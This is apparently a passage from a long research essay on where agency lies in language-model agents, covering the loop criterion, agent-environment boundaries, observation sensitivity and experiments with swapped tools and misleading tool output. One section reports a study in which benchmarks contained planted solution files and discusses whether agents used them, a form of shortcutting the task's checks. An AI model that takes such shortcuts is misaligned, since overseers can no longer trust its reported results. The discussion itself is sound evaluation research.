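Of the tasks that people found easiest, those that take a skilled person under half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents and only 11% were easy, judged by average partial score. Yuan and colleagues attribute much of this to tasks like closing the moving pop-up, which a person does easily but an agent working from occasional screenshots cannot do reliably.

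## What the loop criterion says and where it leaves the boundary open

Coding agents and computer-use agents both run in a loop in which they act on an environment and observe the result, which influences their next action. Under the loop criterion, this loop is the mark of an agent, and whatever closes it is either the agent itself or the point where the agent ends.

Definitions of this kind are older than language models. Bent cites a 1999 textbook that defines an agent as something that takes sensory input from its environment and acts on it, usually in an interaction with no set end.

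### Three causal links

Let A(t) be the action at step t, E the state of the environment, and O(t+1) the next observation. The loop is closed when

A(t) → E → O(t+1) → A(t+1)

where each arrow means "affects". One thing affects another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second or its probability.

The three links also have to connect in a circuit. If a program writes to a log file and reads a thermometer, its action changes the environment and the environment affects its observation. Each link seems to be present, but there is no circuit because nothing the program writes in the log alters the temperature.

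Reinforcement learning describes almost the same loop. In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of the next state s′ and reward r after action a in state s, so it covers the links from action to environment to observation. The policy covers the link from observation to the next action. The main difference is that reinforcement learning includes a reward, a number that defines the agent's goal. The loop criterion has no reward, so a circuit can satisfy it without a goal.

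An action also has to leave the system before it can affect anything. *Agents and Environments*, a textbook section, distinguishes the command an agent issues from the action that results. An agent may order 12 rolls of paper and receive none because the shop has run out. A tool call is a command in this sense, and its effect depends on the harness and the operating system.

A harness can also break the link from environment to observation. Agentless does this when it reports every edit as successful before any file has changed. That reply can influence the model's next output, but it contains no information about the environment.

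### Loops that stay inside the text

Even when no tool runs, a language model's text generation forms a loop, because each token it generates joins the context and affects the next.

The weather report that Llama 4 Scout invented for London is an example. The report affected the model's answer just as a real observation would have, but it didn't depend on the actual weather in London because the loop stayed within the text.

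Such a loop can still be useful. A model that rereads its working may catch an arithmetic mistake, because the check needs no new information. But rereading cannot show whether a test passes.

It is hard to say exactly when a circuit leaves the text. If one tool call saves notes to a file and a later call reads them back, the circuit passes through the disk but returns only the model's own words. If the agent is the weights alone, even the context is outside it, so every token is an action on the environment and every response is a closed loop.

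To exclude text-only loops, one must first decide that the context isn't part of the environment, and that decision already settles part of the boundary.

### Five test cases

The table applies the criterion to five setups, with the context counted as part of the system.

| Setup | Does the action affect the environment? | Does that change affect the next observation? | Does the observation affect the next action? | Closed loop? |
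|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, the heater warms the room | Yes, the reading rises | Yes, the heater goes off at the set temperature | Yes |
| Single-answer classifier | Perhaps, if somebody uses the label | No, the next image is unrelated | Yes, a different image can get a different label | No |
| Chatbot with a human replying | Yes, the person reads the message | Yes, the person's reply responds to it | Yes, the reply enters the context | Yes |
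| Fixed script of tool calls | Yes, the commands change files | Yes, later output reflects the changes | No, the next command is already written | No |
| ReAct run | Yes, when a tool call changes something | Yes, when the harness returns the result | Yes, when the model's output depends on it | Yes |

The thermostat is a difficult case because it has a closed loop, but few people think it is an agent in any interesting sense. One can accept it as a minimal agent, or treat a closed loop as necessary but not sufficient for agency. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) take the stricter view. They point out that an electric door also interacts with its surroundings but does not determine how. In their account, an agent's actions must depend partly on what that individual has learned and done over time. A thermostat fails this condition because it responds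 to 18 degrees today exactly as it did last winter.

Whether a classifier meets the loop criterion depends on where it is used. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call with no external action as a "degenerate special case" of an agent call. But if a company uses a classifier to block spam and the spammers change their wording in response, the classifier's labels affect the messages it later receives. This closes the loop over several weeks, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed.

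The chatbot and the person are each part of the other's loop, so the criterion applies equally well in both directions. Bent, by contrast, excludes basic chatbots because they have no lasting effect on their environment.

A file that runs `pytest -q`, makes a prepared edit and runs `pytest -q` again is a fixed script. The test reports change, but nothing in the script depends on them. If a programmer adds one line that undoes the edit when the second test run fails, the loop closes, so under the loop criterion a single line of code can separate an agent from a non-agent. A batch of clicks requested in one response is also a fixed script until the next screenshot arrives, unless the harness stops it after an error.

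The ReAct run passes for the same reason as the failing-tests example, where the report that one test still failed led to a second edit. But it might not pass at every step. A model that repeats the same action whatever comes back is no longer using its observations. To tell whether a model is using them, we have to change an observation and see whether the next action changes.

### From a loop to a boundary

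A closed loop may seem to show that the model is the agent. Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. In a ReAct run, actions affect the environment, the environment affects observations, and observations affect later actions.
2. Where a circuit like this serves a goal, there is an agent.
3. So there is an agent in a ReAct run.
4. The agent is the part of the setup that closes the circuit.
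5. The model closes the circuit, because it turns each observation into the next action.
6. So the agent is the model.

The first claim is empirical and usually true. The second is a definition, and anyone who doesn't want to count thermostats as agents may want to add conditions to it. The problem is inferring where an agent is located from the fact that one exists.

The model turns observations into actions, but the harness completes the loop by running each call, returning the result and starting the next model call. The argument that the model is the agent because of its role in the loop therefore applies equally to the harness. It also applies equally to the environment, since without a disk there would be no test results to return.

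In Zhu and Cai's summary of the process, the model proposes, the harness mediates and the environment changes. They conclude, correctly, that the harness is part of the causal system, but this doesn't settle whether it is part of the agent.

The circuit has roughly four stages, if the harness is split into the code that handles outgoing calls and the code that handles incoming results:

```
context    → model           → tool call
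tool call  → outgoing code   → command
command    → environment     → raw output
raw output → incoming code   → context
```

Separating an agent from its environment requires cutting this loop in two places. If the cuts fall on both sides of the model, the agent is the model alone, and the harness is part of the environment. If they fall on both sides of the environment, the agent is the model plus the harness. The run is identical in both cases.

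A ring of four stages has 12 connected portions that could be called the agent: four single stages, four pairs and four groups of three. One is the environment by itself. In that description, the operating system "acts" by producing output, and the model and harness are the surroundings that respond with a command. This sounds absurd because the operating system isn't pursuing the goal of fixing the tests, but closure doesn't rule it out, since goals are not part of the criterion.

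Researchers draw the boundary between agent and environment in different places. Seong and colleagues put the harness inside the agent, whereas *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as a "cognitive environment" in which the agent's reasoning takes place. *EnvHarness* (2026) also puts the harness inside the agent, but adds a second layer of software on the environment's side, which alters the states, rules and observations of a training world without changing the underlying simulator. Code that shortens observations could therefore belong to the agent's harness or to the environment's, depending on who wrote it and why.

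### What changes when the boundary moves

The choice of boundary affects more than labels, because it changes some of the quantities that researchers use to describe an agent. Jiang (2019) showed this for reinforcement learning in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*.

Jiang's example is a program that learns to play video games from the screen. The screen has more detail than the program needs, so some code shrinks the image before passing it to a neural network. One can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, which then supplies small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives large ones. The learning algorithm behaves the same either way, but the optimal policy (the rule that earns the most reward on average) may differ, because an agent that receives the large image could use details that the shrinking removes.

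The same thing can happen in a coding agent. Suppose a bug has two equally likely causes, and the only clue to the right one is in the middle of a long test report. The harness cuts out the middle before the model receives the report. Consider only the first edit:

| | Agent = model | Agent = model + harness |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the agent | The shortened report | The full report |
| Best possible success rate | 50% | 100% |
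| Actual success rate | 50% | 50% |

The actual success rate is the same in both columns because it is a property of the run. Jiang makes the general point that a fixed policy's average return doesn't depend on the boundary, since one can estimate it by averaging the returns of many runs. The boundary does change the standard for comparison. If the agent is the model, a wrong first edit was bad luck, because no policy could have done better. If the agent includes the harness, the same edit was an avoidable mistake, because the agent discarded the clue.

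The difference also matters for training. Jiang describes a learner that copies demonstrations from an optimal policy with access to more information. Because the demonstrator can identify the state it has reached, it can always collect the final reward. It therefore has no reason to do the earlier work that would improve the odds for a learner without that information, and its demonstrations can be completely useless to the learner. Similarly, an agent recorded with the full test report might go straight to the right edit and never demonstrate how to ask for the missing part.

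These results show that "the agent made a mistake", unlike "half the runs failed", is incomplete until somebody says what the agent consists of. They don't show that every boundary is equally good.

### The control rule

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. For example, a person who knows exactly how a Rubik's cube works may still have to solve it.

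This usually puts the boundary inside the body of a robot or animal. A robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, as do an animal's muscles and skeleton. The reward also counts as external, even if a computer inside the robot calculates it, because an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left.

The model can produce any text as a tool call, but it cannot change how the harness parses that text, how much output the harness returns, how many steps it allows or which commands it refuses. If the model is the proposed agent, the rule therefore places all of these in the environment. The project files are also part of the environment, because an edit happens only if the harness and the operating system carry it out.

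Two problems weaken this apparently clear case for drawing the boundary around the model. First, the rule refers to what "the agent" can change, so one needs a candidate for the agent before applying it. Second, the rule excludes too much. The model cannot change its own weights during an ordinary run, so if the rule applies to every component, the weights are outside the agent as well. Sutton and Barto were writing about systems that learn, where the policy is what changes.

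The rule works better when it is tied to a particular process of change. When a company trains a model inside a fixed harness, training can alter the weights but not the harness, so it makes sense to treat the harness as environment. In SIA, the self-revising system described earlier, both can change between executions, so neither is fixed if the whole revision process is under study. Gertler and colleagues note that agents increasingly modify the infrastructure around them. When they do, the limit of their control may move from one run to the next.

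Sutton and Barto say that the boundary can lie in different places for different purposes, and that in practice the choice of states, actions and rewards determines where it goes. In an exercise about driving, they suggest that the actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the turning forces on the tyres, or choices of where to go. They leave the reader to work out whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free.

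The boundary between a coding agent and its environment also depends on what counts as an action. Its actions could be single tokens, tool calls, changes to files or decisions about which bug to fix. If they are tokens, even the code that appends them to the context is part of the environment, but if they are changes to files, the agent includes the code that carries out the edits.

### Four conditions, each relative to a frame

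Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this point from the boundary to agency as a whole. They start from four conditions:

- Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
- Source of action: the system is the source of what it does.
- Normativity: the system has goals or norms.
- Adaptivity: the system steers its behaviour in light of those goals.

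The conditions come largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009), which lists three because it treats having a norm and regulating behaviour by it as one condition.

Abel and colleagues argue that judging whether a system meets any of the four requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. They call a set of these choices a reference frame. For individuality, they rely partly on Jiang and partly on Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or as a separate object.

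The source of an action depends on which causes the analysis includes. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), by Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, measures this effect in simulated creatures. Each creature had a network of up to eight on-off nodes: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes between them. The creatures evolved over 30,000 generations to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. With only one sensor, the task required more memory, and hidden nodes made up a larger share of the direct causes of movement in the creatures that learned the task well.

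It is possible to measure how far an action comes from within, but Juel and colleagues first had to decide which nodes were sensors. For a language-model agent, the hard question is whether the context is sensory input to the weights or the system's memory. Nearly everything that distinguishes one action from the next comes from outside if the context is input, but much of that influence comes from inside if the context is memory.

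Goals are even easier to find if any goal counts. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sends the same setting could have the "goal" of sending it, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. In reinforcement learning, a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from these.

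Adaptivity depends on which changes count. A model with fixed weights is adaptive in the sense that it responds differently when a test fails than when it passes. It is equally accurate to call the model a fixed function that adapts to nothing, because the rule that connects contexts to responses stays the same throughout the run.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames for later work. The argument shows that any verdict on agency requires some choices. Their claim that those choices are arbitrary is stronger and needs more support. For example, one can attribute a goal to a rock, but gravity is plainly a better explanation.

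### Boundaries that systems draw for themselves

Barandiaran and colleagues would reject letting an observer choose the boundary, because their first condition is that an agent must define its own individuality. If an agent's identity depended on an observer, they argue, the observer would also have to be an agent with an identity, which would require another observer, and so on without end.

A living cell avoids this regress because it produces and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues put most robots in the same category as the workplace, since designers and observers decide what counts as part of a robot.

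They also explain why a closed loop is not enough. Their model has two equations for the interaction between a system in state S and an environment in state E, and a third for what makes the system an agent:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q

The first pair of equations describes a loop in which the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on the other. Swapping the labels "system" and "environment" doesn't change their form. Q is the set of conditions under which the two interact, and the last equation adds that the system changes one or more of those conditions, p, over some period T. A diver and someone falling off a cliff undergo nearly the same physical process on the way down, but the diver caused it by jumping.

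This asymmetry rules out the idea that a room acts on its thermostat, but it does not separate a model from its harness, because each changes the conditions of the other's next step. A tool call can change how later commands run by installing a program or switching the working folder. The harness can change what the model receives by removing a tool or shortening the history.

Under the stricter requirement of self-maintenance, neither the weights, the harness, nor the pair is an agent, because none of them produces or repairs itself as a cell does. More recently, *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, and *A Matter of Time* (2026) grounds it in how a system's processes sustain one another.

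That position is consistent, but it concerns a more demanding kind of agency than choosing actions for a goal and revising them in light of results. A coding agent could do both very well without maintaining itself. Something other than self-maintenance still has to set the boundary for this weaker kind of agency.

One suggestion is to find the boundary statistically, using a Markov blanket. This is a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once those states are known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. But a tool-call loop seems to have more than one blanket. The context and the model's output separate the weights from everything else, while the commands and their raw output separate the model and harness from the files. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports doubts about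 applying blankets to open systems whose boundaries are porous or short-lived. *A Matter of Time* treats blankets only as a way of redescribing an organisation that must be identified by other means.

### Choosing a frame by what it predicts

The best reply to frame dependence is that some frames help people predict and explain more than others. Abel and colleagues raise this possibility, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so is useful. Speed is also relative to a frame, but that doesn't make measurements of it arbitrary.

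Experimenters already choose frames in this way. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) examines whether one agent can improve in some environments without getting materially worse in others. Each version of the agent keeps the same code, prompts and initial tools across environments, and the description of each environment is the same for every agent compared. Without this division between agent and environment, a better score could mean that a developer had written special instructions for one of the tests.

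For other questions, a boundary around the model would be misleading. Zhu and Cai discuss SWE-agent, whose developers designed commands and feedback specifically for language models. The developers reported a score of 12.5% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, though that score is now only of historical interest. If a redesigned interface changes what the same class of model can do, the weights alone don't explain the result.

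Still, we cannot always choose between frames by how well they predict. One full description can place the harness in the model's environment, and another can treat the model and harness as a pair acting on the files. Both predict the same run because they differ only in where they put the boundary. The frames differ in how well they explain what happens when the model or harness changes. If a model shows the same habit under many harnesses, a boundary around the model gives the shorter explanation, but if the habit disappears when the harness stops trimming test reports, an explanation that leaves out the harness will fail.

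## Whether observations change what the system does next

When a ReAct run gets stuck repeating itself, the harness still carries out each action and returns a result, but the results don't change what the system does next.

Reading the code would not reveal this problem. It takes an experiment to show whether observations affect behaviour, and how much.

### Measuring observation sensitivity

Observation sensitivity is the size of that effect. For two possible observations, o and o′, it is the gap between

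P(next action | do(O = o)) and P(next action | do(O = o′))

with the rest of the context the same in both. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the observation instead of waiting for it to occur. This matters because ordinary logs can mislead. A difficult bug might lead to both long error reports and many edits, so the two would go together in the logs even if the reports had no effect on the edits.

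It is unusually easy to test whether an observation changes what a language-model agent does next. An experimenter can save the context partway through a run, make two copies that differ only in the last observation, and sample the next response from each copy as many times as the budget allows. The same test can't be run on a person, because they would remember the first trial.

Take the search program with two failing tests, just after the first edit. In one copy of the context, the test report says that one test still fails. In the other, it says that all 16 pass. Suppose that 100 samples from each copy come out as follows:

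| Next action | "1 failed, 15 passed" | "16 passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the file again | 90 | 1 |
| Tell the user the work is done | 2 | 95 |
| Anything else | 8 | 4 |

A common way to measure the gap is to add up the absolute differences in probability and halve the total:

½ × (|0.90 − 0.01| + |0.02 − 0.95| + |0.08 − 0.04|) = 0.93

The result is 0 if the observation makes no difference and 1 if the two observations never lead to the same action. A fixed script scores 0 for any pair of observations.

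A score for how much observations change the next action applies only to the pair of observations compared and the way actions were grouped. If every difference in wording counts as a different action, almost any change in the observation will seem to matter. A test of the next action alone can also miss a delayed effect, as when a model continues with its plan for two steps and then returns to the error. A high score doesn't mean the system responds usefully, since a program that chose its next command by counting the letters in a test report would also score high.

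### Would the system adapt if its actions had different effects?

A thermostat set to 20 degrees scores 1 when the two observations are 17 and 23 degrees. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a harder test, which a thermostat fails. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

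Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The mouse chooses left or right and moves that way 75% of the time, but otherwise slides in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets so slippery that the mouse moves the way it chose only 25% of the time. The two figures change places, and a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left. One that went on choosing right would fail the test.

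Kenton and colleagues distinguish between changing a value and changing the mechanism that produces it. In their example, putting a mouse in the left square changes its position once, while changing the ice alters how the mouse's position depends on its choice. Similarly, replacing one test report in a tool loop changes a value, while altering what a tool does changes a mechanism.

The system also needs a way to find out about the change. The mouse could learn from repeated trials on the new ice, and a person could be told.

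If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by this test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test.

Kenton and colleagues draw the same two conclusions about reinforcement learning. A trained policy whose weights no longer change is generally not an agent, because it will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The policy and its training process together are an agent, because retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. They consider this an insight rather than a flaw in the definition, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

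A language model's weights are also frozen during a run, but the way the system acts can still change because the model responds to the whole history in its context, which grows during the run. A game-playing policy that receives only the current screen cannot discover during play that two buttons have changed places, but a model whose context includes its earlier actions and their results might. One can test whether the system's behaviour changes, but whether this counts as a change of policy depends on the choice of frame.

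Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that a system must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can produce the best policy under each of a large enough set of such changes. This holds for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, because those policies together contain enough information to reconstruct the causes and effects in the environment. But the proof covers only problems in which the decision does not affect the environment, such as labelling images. Most tool calls do affect it, so the theorem does not directly apply to tool loops.

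### Two tools with swapped effects

Suppose an agent manages the worker processes on a server. It has two tools, `add_worker` and `remove_worker`, and both return the current number of workers. Four are running, and the user asks for six. Before the run, somebody swaps the code behind the two tools but leaves their names and descriptions unchanged.

The model calls `add_worker`, and the harness returns "3 workers running". A system that adapts will now call `remove_worker` three times and stop at six. One that doesn't will keep calling `add_worker` until the server has no workers left.

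| Candidate | Does it adapt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in one call | Not on the first call | The context is the same as it was before the swap |
| Harness alone | Not usually | It runs whatever code is behind the name in the tool call |
| Model and harness in a run | Possibly | The history shows the count moving the wrong way |
| Model, harness and training process | Yes, if training includes the swapped tools | Training would favour `remove_worker` from the start |

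The swap cannot affect the model's first response, because nothing in the context reveals it. By the second call, the context contains the surprising count, and the same weights may well produce `remove_worker`. A single call can therefore respond to evidence of the swap but cannot gather any. The weights may pass the test if it is fair to state the change in the context, as one would tell a person about it, but they fail if the test requires gathering the evidence.

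One could test the harness alone by replacing the model with a recording of its earlier responses. The harness would run `add_worker` as many times as the recording called for it. A programmer could make the harness pass this test by adding a rule that switches tools whenever the count moves away from the target, but it would still fail for any swap the programmer had not foreseen.

The model and its tools can adapt together only if the tools return useful information and the model uses it. If the tools returned "OK" instead of a count, no model could detect the swap without another way to count the workers.

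Counting the training process as part of the system makes the test easier to pass but less informative about the running system. The larger system includes the company's engineers and their choice of training tasks. By the same reasoning, a thermostat considered together with its designers also passes.

In an experiment close to this case, *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave models 28 tools in a simulated computer system. The tools had meaningless names such as `fn_3d8a` and no descriptions, so the models had to learn what each one did by trying it. Each episode had five tasks, and in one version some of the names moved to different tools between tasks.

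The 15 models completed an average of 93% of episodes when the tools had ordinary names, 32% when the names were meaningless, and 23% when the names also moved. (Toh and colleagues also report a fall from 93% to 3%, but that includes the effects of random tool failures and time limits.) Results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode whether or not the names moved, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 100% to 90% when they moved, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 45% to zero. Eight of the models completed no more than 5% of episodes even when the meaningless names didn't move, so their scores could fall by at most 5 percentage points.

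An agent can recover from such a change efficiently. Suppose it wants to read a file, but the old name of the reading tool now tests a network connection. The agent can try the old name of the network tool, then the old name of whichever tool that call runs, and so on until it reaches the reading tool. Toh and colleagues found that the models instead repeated calls that no longer worked or searched through all the tools. More reasoning effort raised completion rates, but mostly because the models searched more.

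Toh and colleagues also gave four of the models a persistent memory outside the weights. With moving names, this raised their completion rate by an average of 14 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 35% to 60%. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) reports a similar benefit from a step that works out how the environment responds to actions and gives the agent the result. The step helped most in complex settings where the model's existing knowledge failed. In both cases, the system adapted better without any retraining of the model.

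Clear information does not always change what a model does. In one test in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), the researchers rewrote the description of a distance-measuring tool to say that it returned a fixed number for testing the connection. In the failed runs, the trained models still called the tool.

### An experiment that changes only the observation

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested how much a ReAct-style agent depends on what its tools return. The agent answered HotpotQA questions and checked FEVER claims, with up to eight steps for each. They varied only the text that tool calls returned, keeping the prompt, tools and sampling settings the same.

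With clean feedback, the agent received the real search results. With no feedback, the harness withheld all evidence, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. With misleading feedback, the harness returned paragraphs from other pages instead of the requested evidence.

| Task | Model | Clean | None | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1) | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
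| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| FEVER (accuracy, %) | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER (accuracy, %) | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match. Every model did worse with misleading feedback than with none. Only the observations changed, so they had a large effect on the runs. However, the scores measure observation sensitivity only indirectly, because they reflect the final answer rather than each next action.

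They do not directly measure gullibility either. With misleading feedback, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps. It may often have recognised that the paragraphs were irrelevant and kept searching until it ran out of steps. That would be sensible, but it would score no higher than believing the wrong paragraph.

The misleading text lowered performance even when it was related to the question. When Zhang and colleagues used pages that belonged to the same question but did not support the answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, compared with 22.3 with no feedback.

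In the recovery condition, only the first search was misleading. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, not far below its clean score of 44.8, so later observations could undo most of the damage from a misleading early one. Zhang and colleagues report a recovery score only for Qwen2.5-7B.

As a possible fix, they also changed the code around the model to run each search twice and discard the result if the two versions had too few words in common. When 70% of the observations were misleading, this improved Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.9 points but reduced Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8. A likely reason is that discarding evidence leaves the model to rely on its own knowledge, and Llama scored only 2.9 without feedback.

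All the models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. The strongest, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, was tested on only 100 HotpotQA questions and not on FEVER. The experiment shows that misleading observations can be worse than none, but current models may react differently.

### Leaving the answer in plain sight

In that experiment, the models had requested the evidence they received. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three benchmarks to see what happens when an agent comes across something useful that it was not looking for.

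In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the working folder. In AppWorld, which covers everyday digital tasks such as managing email and calendars in simulated apps, the researchers added a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

A solution counted as discovered if a command's output revealed it to the agent, and as used if the agent ran any command that referred to it, even just to read it. The table gives both as percentages of runs.

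| Model | Terminal-Bench: discovered / used | SWE-bench Verified: discovered / used | AppWorld: discovered / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 / 37.1 | 98.2 / 17.4 | 97.5 / 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 100.0 / 0.3 |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on command-line tasks | 79.7 / 50.3 | 93.9 / 14.8 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

When Engländer and colleagues added an editing tool to the basic shell in SWE-agent, gpt-oss-120b's use of planted solutions on SWE-bench Verified fell from 16.0% to 8.4%. The same tool raised the model's success rate on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, from 5.8% to 50.8%. The researchers suggest that models have learned to go straight to an editing tool when they have one, instead of examining the folder first.

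More reasoning effort made gpt-oss-120b use the solution more often on Terminal-Bench, from 11.1% of runs at low effort to 37.1% at high effort. It also found the solution more often, but even among the runs where it found one, use rose from about 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, it hardly ever used the solution at any level of effort.

Fine-tuning had mixed effects. On AppWorld, a model trained on AppWorld tasks used the solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the same base model trained on a broader range of command-line tasks. The narrowly trained model succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%), but the broadly trained model did slightly better when each had ten attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a model trained on similar bug-fixing tasks used the solution more often (21.5% against 14.8%), although this model was trained only once. Engländer and colleagues also tried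 three kinds of training designed to make models use what they found, and none of them worked.

They conclude that current agents are "open-loop sequence generators" that look things up without revising their strategy. This goes too far, because Zhang and colleagues' agents depended heavily on their search results, and an agent that never revised anything could not recover from a misleading first search. The two experiments used different models, but together they suggest that an agent can be very sensitive to information it requests and much less so to information it happens upon.

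### Could the models be avoiding a cheat?

Another possible explanation is that the model notices the solution but doesn't use it because doing so looks like cheating. That would be a reasonable decision, but someone testing only behaviour could easily mistake it for inattention, since the next action would be the same.

Engländer and colleagues checked for something similar by using GLM-4.7 to review the reasoning that followed each discovery in runs where the agent did not use the solution. It found no suspicion of a trap in the reasoning, and a stated preference for the agent's own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. In more than 96% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, the reasoning did not mention the solution at all.

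This evidence is weaker than it seems, because GLM-4.7 had no category for "this would be cheating". It could have classified such a thought as a preference for the model's own approach, or as a case where the model mentioned the solution and moved on. Cases of the second kind made up 44.6% of the total for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench. Training could also have made a model tend to avoid ready-made answers without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

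A test with file names is more convincing. When the researchers put the Terminal-Bench solution in a file called `README.md`, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of runs, almost the same rate as for `solution.sh`. A model can't tell that a README contains the solution until it opens the file, so if the models were avoiding the solution on principle, they should have been more likely to open `README.md` than `solution.sh`.

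The effects of prompting are harder to interpret. When the researchers responded to each discovery by asking whether anything the agent had observed might be relevant, use of the solution rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. When they explicitly told the agent to find and run the file, use reached 95%. Engländer and colleagues take this as evidence that the models can use the solution but do not think to. But both messages could also have reassured a reluctant model that using it was allowed. A general instruction to be curious and not to assume that the given approach was the only one raised use only from 29.3% to 30.1%.

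Inattention is therefore the better explanation for the Terminal-Bench results. The AppWorld results are less clear, because the command's description makes its function obvious and the models almost never used it, even with more reasoning. They would behave the same way if they were deliberately refusing to cheat. Researchers could test this by telling the agent that it may use any command it finds, without mentioning the solution. If the agent still almost never used the command, reluctance to cheat would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also plant something equally useful but clearly legitimate, such as a colleague's note about the cause of a bug.

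### Sensitivity and competence

In these experiments, the same model can respond to one observation and ignore another, and its response can change when somebody adds a tool or a memory. The results therefore do not support a simple division between agents that respond to observations and agents that don't. A measurement of observation sensitivity describes how one model responds to particular observations in a particular harness.

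How much a system depends on its observations is also a poor guide to how well it does its task. GPT-4o scored 52.7 on HotpotQA without receiving any evidence, because it had learned many of the answers in training. A model that has learned fewer answers may depend far more on its observations and still do worse.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured competence and adaptation separately. They took command-line tasks an agent had already solved and changed something the successful strategy relied on. For example, a folder the agent had written to might become read-only. The instructions and the test for success stayed the same. They kept a changed task only if the original solution now failed and another one worked.

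On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. The lower figure may still be too high, because GPT-5.5 helped create the tasks and the researchers discarded any changed task that it never solved.

On the original Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 75.9% of the time and Kimi-2.6 73.8%. After the changes, GPT-5.4-mini dropped to 46.6% and Kimi-2.6 only to 61.4%, a difference that could not be predicted from their original scores.

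The models recovered a substantial part of their lost performance when they were told what had changed, so some of the difficulty was working out what was wrong. But they often saw the evidence and still failed to adapt. Singh and colleagues found that the models that adapted better were more likely to use the evidence to diagnose the problem and make a new plan. The weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed and then gave up early.

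## The case for locating agency in the model's weights

Many researchers treat the model as the agent without defending that choice. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trains language models to use a search engine, calls the model the policy and the search engine part of the environment. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, describes pre-trained language models as agents whose environment is the interface through which people send them text.

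The reasoning behind this convention has four steps:

1. In a run, the agent is whatever selects actions in the light of observations.
2. The weights do the selecting, because they determine how likely each action is in a given context.
3. The loop code carries out whatever the model selects. It is short, and it works the same way for every task.
4. So the agent is the model, and the harness belongs to its environment.

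The loop criterion treated the harness and even the disk as equal candidates for agency because they also help close the loop. Locating agency in the model's weights avoids this weakness, since the harness and disk help carry out actions but do not select them.

Strictly speaking, the serving software makes the selection, because it draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. But it uses only those probabilities, so it cannot itself favour an edit in response to a failed test.

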